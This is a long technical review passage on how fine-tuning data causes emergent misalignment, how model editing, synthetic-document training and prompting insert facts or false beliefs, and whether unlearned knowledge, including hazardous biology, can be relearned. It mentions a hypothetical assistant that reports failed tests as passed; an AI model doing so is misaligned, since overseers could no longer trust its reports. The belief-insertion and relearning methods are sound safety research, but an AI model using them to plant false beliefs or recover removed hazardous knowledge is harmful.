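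### Which bad advice matters

If a few stored examples caused emergent misalignment, removing them should end it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on all of them and estimated how much each example had contributed to harmful answers on 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each choice of data. For comparison, they also removed examples according to WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

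| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the harmfulness ratings lack. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples reduced misalignment by only 5 points, so the broad misalignment can't depend on a few memorized examples. Training on low-influence examples alone still misaligned the model, and training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, misaligned it slightly more than training on the whole set.

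The linear model behaves similarly, because adding more logs makes little difference once it has trained on many. In OLMo, one pass through 1% of the data was not enough, but that is only about four weight updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

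Paulo and colleagues sorted the training examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Training on the top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group produced about 20 points less, with a fairly steady decline in between. Scores calculated from one type of question, such as everyday advice, also worked reasonably well for other types, such as the model's view of the world. One would expect this if the different kinds of harm share a computation.

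But the scores may partly measure how well an example teaches bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth of examples also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to slightly below 80%. Some of the difference in broad harm could therefore come from the model learning the narrow task less well.

The most influential examples also varied between models. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using OLMo's own. So an example's influence depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the text, which fits the idea that narrow training strengthens something already in the model.

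Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. Wang and colleagues, who created the datasets, had found that subtly wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The findings may disagree because the studies used different models, or because Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets while Paulo and colleagues compared examples within one dataset.

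*Concept Influence* reports larger effects in datasets that were half good examples and half bad. Training Qwen2.5-7B on only the top 10–20% of examples could make it much more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the average evil score was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times that after training on the selected examples. Much of the increase probably comes from leaving out good examples that counteract the bad ones. Selecting among examples that are all bad, as Paulo and colleagues did, is a harder test.

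### From insecure code to unrelated harm

Insecure code looks nothing like a recommendation to commit a crime, so a link between their gradients would be stronger evidence of a shared computation than a link between two kinds of bad advice, such as career and medical advice. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such a link in a Qwen model and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and measured how similar the gradients of these answers were to those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They used only the last four blocks of layers and did not correct for curvature.

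They report the results as an AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The Mistral result suggests that training on insecure code and training on unrelated harmful answers would change the weights in similar ways. In Qwen the link is weak, much like the small difference that Nadaf found at the first training step in another Qwen model. Both AUCs also come from models already trained on the insecure examples. Such a model should assign a higher probability to insecure code than to secure code, which alone could make the gradients differ. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain either model without the high-scoring code, so the experiment shows an association but not causation.

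They did retrain in a second experiment, using the training data of Tülu 3. From 939,343 examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from another dataset. They then trained three small models and used an automated attack to try to make them comply with harmful requests:

| Model | Success of attack, all data | After filtering by gradients | After filtering by a language model that read the texts |
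|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Most of the data looks harmless, which is probably why reading it helped so little. The gradient filter was unusually likely to remove math solutions with Python error messages, simple coding tasks, and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such direct answers may strengthen a general habit of complying, but they call these patterns suggestive and have not tested them separately. If they are right, ordinary coding data could weaken an assistant's refusals even if it contains no bad examples.

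The gradients for this filter came from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights, yet the filter also worked for Llama and Olmo. This seems to contradict the differences between models that Paulo and colleagues found. Perhaps a rough ranking of a million varied examples transfers more easily than a fine ranking of a few thousand similar ones. Reddy and colleagues also found, in their work on insecure code, that gradient similarity did not always transfer to another model's answers.

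### Sources of harmful characters in web text

If narrow training strengthens a character that the model already has, that character must come from pre-training. Vetter and colleagues looked for its sources, starting with 23 features that could each cause misaligned answers in one of four open-weight models. The models' own training data isn't public, so they ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each document activated a feature on average. These rankings show which texts a feature responds to now, but not which ones created it, so they are not influence scores. *Concept Influence* likewise found that scores based on internal activity and scores based on gradients formed two separate groups, so they may measure different things.

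The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking or ironic writing on many subjects. Much of this text isn't harmful in itself, and no single kind of document explains all the features. This fits the earlier finding that a broad range of stories influenced the shutdown reply.

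Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. When the researchers lightly rewrote documents to remove web clutter and paired them with suitable user prompts, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

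The outcome was different when a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 27B to 10.42%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents raised it to only 3.96%, so the villainous content mattered. Material chosen for one model's feature also raised misalignment in another model.

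Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. This would explain why the same content had a larger effect when it appeared as an assistant's answer. It also fits the experiments on base models, where the label "Assistant" was important. But the answers differed from the web documents in both style and format, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Testing this would require human-written questions and answers with the same content.

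## Editing facts, beliefs and moral judgments

Nobody can say exactly what should follow from the many examples used in fine-tuning, but when model editing changes a single fact, much of what else should change follows logically. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Researchers can list these expected results in advance and compare them with what the edit did.

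### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known method that locates a fact in a model and then edits it there is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats certain middle layers of a language model as a lookup table. When the model reads a name, its internal activity at that point serves as a key. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a value, which carries information about the named person to later layers. To make a model complete "The sibling of Prince is" with "Nicholas Carminowe", the editor takes four steps:

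1. Find a layer. In a procedure called causal tracing, the editor copies internal activity from one run of the model into another, one layer at a time, and measures how much the answer changes. Layers with a large effect are candidates for the edit, though whether this is a good way to choose one is a separate question.
2. Record the key $k$, the activity that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject, "Prince".
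3. Find a new value. Without changing any weights, the editor searches for a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the old value, $Wk$.
4. Change the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$.

The simplest change that does this is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}.$$

(ROME adds a correction that makes the edit disturb common keys less.) The added part has rank one, which means that it moves every value along the same line, $v - Wk$. On a prompt with a different key $k'$, the value moves by

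$$\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}\,(v - Wk).$$

This is the ratio from the linear model, with keys in place of features. "The mother of Prince" ends with the same name as "The sibling of Prince", so the two keys are probably similar. If the ratio is 0.8, the edit pushes the answer about the mother towards "Nicholas Carminowe" 80% as hard as the answer about the sibling. "The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe" ends with a different name. If its ratio is 0.1, the edit hardly affects its answer, and pushes it towards the wrong name. This kind of edit can therefore change a fact that should stay the same and fail to change one that should, however well the model represents families.

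### One edit and six kinds of ripple

The new sibling is an example from RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) presented in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It tests six kinds of ripple:

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
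| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

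Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights, all now long out of date. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was only 38–66%. Accuracy on the alias questions was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization was much lower and varied a lot. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them.

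The edits also damaged unrelated facts about the same subject. When the researchers used ROME on GPT-2, the model kept only 37.6% of these facts and got 26.5% of the edits' logical consequences right. This is unsurprising given the formula above, since all facts about Prince have similar keys.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues began the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 29 points higher on average than it did after a ROME edit. The model could evidently draw many of these inferences from the new fact when the prompt included it.

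They also examined 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, an evasive answer such as "a mystery" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. If the edits had simply left separately stored facts unchanged, the old answer should have been the most common. The comparison is somewhat biased against old answers, because on questions where nothing should change, the old answer is correct and can't appear among the failures. Even so, the edits seem to have disturbed many of these facts.

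### Predicting where an edit spreads

Qin and colleagues measured the gradient similarity between an edited fact and the facts that should change with it. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B using ROME and MEMIT, a version of ROME for making many edits at once. Facts whose gradients were more similar to the edited fact's tended to change more successfully, with correlations as high as 0.85. The points in their plots fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant relationship for facts that should have stayed the same.

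Even when gradient similarity is high, a change may not make sense. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They tended to give the same answer when asked which language he speaks. The gradient for the edit was much more similar to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the one for "Arabic". The edit seems to have made "Syria" more likely near DiCaprio's name without consistently updating related facts about him.

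Edits can also affect facts with no logical connection to the target. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked for these with a simpler measure called CLaRE. They record a model's internal activity at the last token of each fact's subject, at the deepest of the layers that causal tracing picks out, and calculate how similar the activity is for two facts:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

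They compared this similarity measure with how much editing one fact changed the other, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models and five editing methods. Rank correlations were 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. The measure also takes little enough compute to map thousands of facts. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts out of 11,427. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links were between facts about different subjects.

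The correlations may be somewhat inflated. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes in a trial edit, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison), though these are still higher than those for gradient similarity.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that CLaRE measures something very close to what these editing methods use as a key. The formula for a rank-one edit already implies that editing one fact will also change facts with similar keys. The high correlations may therefore mostly reflect how the editing methods work, and we can't infer from them that the model stores two facts in one place. CLaRE also predicts only how much an answer will change, not whether the change is correct.

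Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, counted right and wrong changes separately. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. These edits therefore had a long reach and hardly any selectivity, in the terms used earlier.

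They then looked at which edits had which effects. When facts that should change together had moderately similar keys, more of them changed correctly, but very similar keys could make things worse if the facts needed different answers. The reason is simple. If one matrix has to turn $k_1$ into $v_1$ and $k_2$ into $v_2$, then

$$W_{\text{new}}(k_1 - k_2) = v_1 - v_2.$$

When the keys are almost identical but the values are far apart, the matrix has to turn a tiny difference between keys into a large difference between values. Among facts that should stay the same, those more similar to the edited fact tended to be damaged more.

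Another pattern depends less on the editing method. Some facts already tended to move together in the weights because of pre-training. For most editing methods, this tendency correlated with more of the wanted changes and was more weakly correlated with the unwanted ones. Though only a correlation, this is the best sign in this research that ripples partly reflect what a model has learned.

Huang and colleagues used these patterns to design an editor that chooses the new values for a whole neighborhood of facts before it changes any weights. It minimizes

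$$\sum_i -\ln p(o_i \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards values that produce the right answers, $o_i$. The second penalizes large changes, especially when a fact's key is close to the key of something that should stay the same ($d_i$). The third keeps the values of two facts close together if their keys are close ($s_{ij}$). The editor refuses an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests on Llama 3 8B. With those refusals included in the scores, logical generalization was 72.1%, compared with 63.1% for the best rival, and relation specificity was 72.4%, compared with 58.7%.

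But this editor, like the others in the comparison, received the related facts as additional edits, which logical rules outside the model had derived. The results show that an editor can write a consistent group of facts into a model, but they provide little evidence about whether editing one fact will also change the facts that follow from it.

### Separate facts or a shallow edit

Suppose that after an edit, a model names Nicholas Carminowe as Prince's sibling but still doesn't name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. The model may store the two facts separately, or the edit may have attached a new answer to a few phrasings without changing whatever the model uses to reason about Prince's family. One way to tell is to insert the same fact into the same model by several methods. If one method also leads the model to name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, separate storage can't explain why the other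 methods didn't.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one they had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where it was true, and they used three methods to insert it:

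- *Prompting.* Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for the model to read before each conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective.
- *AlphaEdit.* This successor to ROME allows only weight changes that leave the values for a sample of existing keys as they were. The researchers turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.
- *Synthetic documents.* A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in the invented world. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

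The researchers tested whether the model used each fact in situations where it mattered only indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained it on 200 true and false answers about other subjects, then checked how it classified the inserted claims.

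| Method | Use in indirect tasks | Under challenge | According to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly successful | Often abandoned | Mostly true |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly failed | Failed | Poor results |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly successful | Mostly held, except for absurd facts | Mostly true, except for absurd facts |

So if an AlphaEdit edit doesn't change a model's answers about related facts, that doesn't show that the model stores those facts separately. The same model could connect them when it learned the false fact from documents or read it in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that AlphaEdit often taught a model one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

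The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which works best with short statements such as "The capital of France is Rome". Slocum and colleagues had to cut long descriptions into such statements, and the short ones lost the context that linked them. When the statements were longer, the key represented the surrounding words as well as the subject. Writing more versions of each statement did not reliably help.

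The small size of the weight change is probably not what makes edits shallow. Slocum and colleagues usually fine-tuned with rank-64 LoRA. When they reduced the rank to 1, one pass through the documents worked much worse, but ten passes worked well again. Rank-1 changes can therefore support a deep belief, at least if training can make them in many parts of the network and uses varied text.

The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. The model then answered direct questions about the false fact almost as well as with varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks. Varied text had helped Berglund and colleagues' models in a similar way.

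The model may have learned some of the ripple effects directly, since forty thousand documents about hot ovens will probably mention many consequences of hot ovens. That seems less likely for the most distant effects, such as when the model that had learned the inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Wide ripple effects also don't show that the model stored the related facts together *before* training. The documents came to about 20 million tokens, which gave the model ample opportunity to build new connections. Most false facts took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. An insertion test this large shows what a model can learn to connect. The results of a small edit may depend mostly on the editing method.

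The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the model's answers across six inserted false facts.

Slocum and colleagues found further differences with stricter probes. They inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the probes specifically to separate false claims from true ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts. They missed only false facts from synthetic documents about recent events: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim. The probes may,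 for example, have picked up traces of the documents' unusually frequent words for surprise.

### One moral edit and many scenarios

Editing a moral judgment has less certain consequences than editing a fact in a family tree. If an edit changes a model's judgment of one lie, no particular judgment of a theft follows logically. If both judgments changed, that would suggest the edit altered something they share.

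Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, report changes of this kind. They assembled 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one, students discuss who did what in a group project, and the model can either give its teammates credit or exaggerate its own part. An edit makes the model choose the good or the bad action in one scenario, or changes its verdict on an action someone else took. The researchers made edits with ROME, with a restricted form of fine-tuning, and with instructions in the prompt. Then they measured *moral accuracy*, the share of correct answers on the other scenarios.

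They found that a single edit could raise or lower moral accuracy across many scenarios, and that changing the weights generally had more effect than a prompt. Questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive, and questions about duties the least. They show the sizes of these shifts only in charts, without giving exact numbers.

One explanation is that the model's answers to all these questions depend partly on a shared moral disposition to answer as a decent person would, and that the edit weakened or strengthened it. But the edit might also have made the model worse at answering any question, or made it favor a particular answer such as "A" or "not wrong".

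Huang and colleagues checked for damage by testing Llama 3 8B before and after five edits:

| Test | Before | After harmful ROME edits | After beneficial ROME edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

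Two of these rows are weaker evidence against general damage than they look. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model could score 62% by always saying yes. The 99.6% on GSM8K is implausibly high for a model of this size from 2024, so the marking may have been too lenient to reveal damage. By contrast, the stable scores in the other two rows make serious general damage unlikely, and the NLI result is also evidence that the model doesn't strongly prefer "True" or "False" on every subject. Damage would not easily explain the improvements in moral accuracy either.

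Answer bias is harder to exclude. The datasets have balanced labels, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. This limits how far a bias can move the score, but a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% could still mean that the model had become stuck on one answer. A fall to 20% would mean that it was systematically choosing the wrong one. The researchers also rewrote some of the dilemmas as open questions without answer options, which is a better safeguard. They used these to test commercial models, whose weights they could not edit, so those results concern instructions in the prompt.

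The virtue questions add to the doubt. In their source dataset, these questions ask whether a word like "brave" fits a character's behavior. That is closer to reading comprehension than to moral choice, and a model could become less honest without getting worse at it. If an edit had shifted the model's preference for one of two answers, one might expect high sensitivity on these questions.

Huang and colleagues did not include a control edit with the same layout but no moral content. They could have changed the model's choice in a scenario about which of two routes to take to work, then measured moral accuracy again. If accuracy had shifted as much as after a moral edit, the layout would be the likely cause.

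### Changing a judgment in different words

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) ran a more basic test of whether an edited moral judgment survives rewording. Their benchmark has more than 1,200 edits under four ethical frameworks: duties, care, virtues, and consequences for well-being. GPT-4 wrote the material. Each edit replaces a common judgment with an unusual one. For example, "cheating on an exam" illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty", and "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability".

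They applied five methods to GPT-2 XL, which is a very old model. The table shows average scores for the 300 specific actions in each framework, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | The edited sentence | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Extra network for edited cases (SERAC) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Examples in the prompt (IKE) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
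| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

After a ROME edit, the model still gave the new judgment when "cheating demonstrates" became "cheating showcases", but usually not when "cheating" became "bending the rules during an exam". Ripa and Davies point out that ROME uses the action as its key, so rewording the action removes the key. On a smaller set of broad actions, Llama-2-7B handled reworded actions better than GPT-2 XL (0.47 against 0.30), but still far from perfectly. These edits behave like stored cases, but LoRA edits to the same model spread to both kinds of rewording, so the narrow spread came from the method, as it did with the false facts.

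Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because moral reasoning is more distributed across a model's weights than factual knowledge is. They can't establish this from their results because they did not run the same methods on matched factual edits. Rewording "cheating" is also very different from posing a different moral question.

To look for wider effects, Ripa and Davies tested other actions that should still receive the original judgment. The probability of that judgment changed by an average of 0.0004 after ROME edits and 0.0009 after LoRA. The measure would miss many changes, so these small averages don't necessarily contradict the broad shifts in moral accuracy. If a model gives the exact word "accountability" a probability of 0.001 before the edit, that probability can't fall by more than that. For care and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL barely preferred the original judgment to the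 new one before the edits, so there may have been little existing judgment to change. The changes on other actions were also smallest in those two frameworks. Ripa and Davies call this test limited, and they did not check whether the edited models still wrote fluent text.

They also used MEMIT to make all 300 edits in a framework at once. If the edits had shifted a shared moral disposition, 300 cynical judgments together should have spread further than one, as varied examples did in the linear model. The average score on reworded actions was 0.26, about the same as for single ROME edits. This is only weak evidence against a shared shift, because each edit taught a different word and some of the new judgments were odd rather than cynical.

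The two studies' results may differ mainly because of the answers available to the model. Many scenarios in Huang and colleagues' tests share a small set of possible answers, so a bias toward one answer can affect hundreds of questions. Each edit in CounterMoral has its own target word, which is seldom a natural answer anywhere else. Answer bias would therefore produce a broad shift in Huang and colleagues' tests and almost none in CounterMoral. A shared disposition could also produce this pattern, because CounterMoral's test was so insensitive, but answer bias requires fewer assumptions.

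The company's engineers could run a fairer test on their assistant. They could change its verdict on "reporting a failed test as passed" from "acceptable" to "wrong", then make an edit with the same layout on a fresh copy, such as changing "a tomato" from "a vegetable" to "a fruit". They could then give both copies failing logs from the billing project and the game, and count the false closing messages. If the count fell only after the first edit, layout or general damage would be hard to use as an explanation. A bias toward answering "A" or "B" would not affect the count either, because the closing messages don't offer those options.

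## Unlearning and relearning

Model editing replaces one answer with another, but sometimes a developer wants a model to lose something altogether, such as a private person's address, instructions for growing a pathogen, or the habit of misreporting tests. Most unlearning methods try to achieve this by further training, unlike the curvature edit described earlier, which deletes weight components. The developer supplies a *forget set* of examples to remove and usually a *retain set* of examples on which the model should stay as it is. The methods below differ mainly in what they do with the forget set:

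- *Gradient ascent*, as described earlier, raises the loss on the forget set. To protect other abilities, developers often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the total loss is $-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$.
- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but it pushes less hard once they are already much less likely than in the original model.
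- *Representation misdirection* (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity in a few layers when it reads text on the forbidden topic, and penalizes any change in that activity on other text.
- *Overriding* trains the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a generic continuation.

These methods can look very effective on direct questions. *RA$^2$* (2026) uses RMU as a baseline and reports that the method reduces the Zephyr model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 27.3%, where guessing would give about 25%.

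### Removing examples or removing a behavior

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call *untraining*, is to get the model the developer would have got by training on everything except the forget set. They reserve *unlearning* for the second, where the forget set is only a sample of some behavior and the goal is a model that never trained on *any* example of it, including those nobody collected. The two goals are the same only if the forget set contains every example.

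Suppose the company's engineers collect 300 billing sessions with false reports, but the training data contain thousands more from other projects. Perfect untraining would remove the false reports that the assistant had stored from those 300 sessions, along with any influence those sessions had on other logs. But if the assistant had learned a general rule from all the sessions, perfect untraining would leave that rule almost unchanged, because the assistant would still learn it from the remaining sessions. Removing the rule would take unlearning in the second sense.

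A method designed for one goal can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when the developers had found only some of the corrupted examples. They also concede that their definition of unlearning needs a well-defined set of examples to leave out, which some general abilities don't have. Dishonest test reporting may not have one either, since a model could learn it partly from novels about liars.

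### Which facts a model loses

If gradient ascent on one fact also damages related facts, well-connected facts should suffer most, because they are related to so many others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and about U.S. senators from 2000 to 2010. They drew a network of people, places and events for each subject, linking those that appear together in the source texts. They then scored each question by the names in it:

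$$\text{score} = \sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question mentions the name $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central figure. A question that mentions one central figure and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After the researchers overrode the answers with generic continuations, the correlations were weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative in every model and both subjects (−0.14 to −0.25), so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts depend on weights shared with many other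 forgotten facts, so almost every step of gradient ascent damages them. The shared weight in the linear model behaves the same way.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to raise or lower the score without changing their meaning. After gradient ascent, raising the score reduced the share of correct answers from 13% to 4%, and lowering it increased the share from 37% to 62%. After overriding, raising the score increased the share of correct answers and lowering it reduced the share. They regard this as their main evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge.

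However, the rewriting changed only the wording, not the fact's connections inside the model, so the result seems to be better evidence about what triggers the forgetting. Gradient ascent on Harry Potter texts may have taught the models to answer badly when familiar names appear, so more names would lead to worse answers. Another result doesn't fit either account well. Questions that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm...") had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent every model's accuracy was 5 to 17 percentage points higher on these questions than on the plain versions.

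### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts are gone from a model's weights. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrained it on 628 questions about those facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning that one event happened in 1948 doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so if the retrained model gets the other years right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

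This works only if the facts are independent. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but can still infer it from the fact that the mountain has a crater.

Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings under which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. For three sets of facts from pre-training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining was more than 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. This ratio overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one returned to 62%, the ratio would be 89%, but the model would have regained only 82% of the original's advantage over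 guessing. Even so, most of the information evidently remained in the model after unlearning.

A small model shows why the facts return together. Let the score for the right answer to question $i$ be

$$s_i = g_i \, k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is what the model knows about the answer and $g_i$ is a gate that lets the knowledge through. Both are 1 before unlearning. The model can lose a fact in several ways, and retraining on other facts affects them differently:

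| What unlearning did | Score on a held-out fact | Score after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed one gate shared by all the facts | 0 | 1 |
| Closed a separate gate for each fact | 0 | 0 |
| Erased the knowledge of each fact | 0 | 0 |

Only the shared gate brings back a held-out fact. When independent facts return together, that is therefore good evidence that unlearning had suppressed them all through one shared mechanism, which the retraining reversed. It is not evidence about how the model stores the facts themselves, because opening the gate would have the same effect whether the model stores each year in separate weights or all of them together.

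If the facts don't return after retraining, they may be gone, or each may be suppressed separately. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit and tried to create a hard case. They taught a model random people's birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retain set. After retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays, the model got 83% of the others right, so even this suppression was apparently largely shared across birthdays.

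Deeb and Roger got different results when they taught birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied the three standard unlearning methods. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two, which is probably close to guessing. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove, so tests on invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is.

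### What the suppression is attached to

But invented facts can also return if the retraining data have the right form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took a Llama-2-7B model that others had fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors and checked whether it could still give their full names when told where and when they were born. Then they retrained it either on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the test questions.

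After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of the names, even though the questions contained them. Training on questions about different authors restored names within a few steps. The gradients of these questions were also much more similar to those of the test questions.

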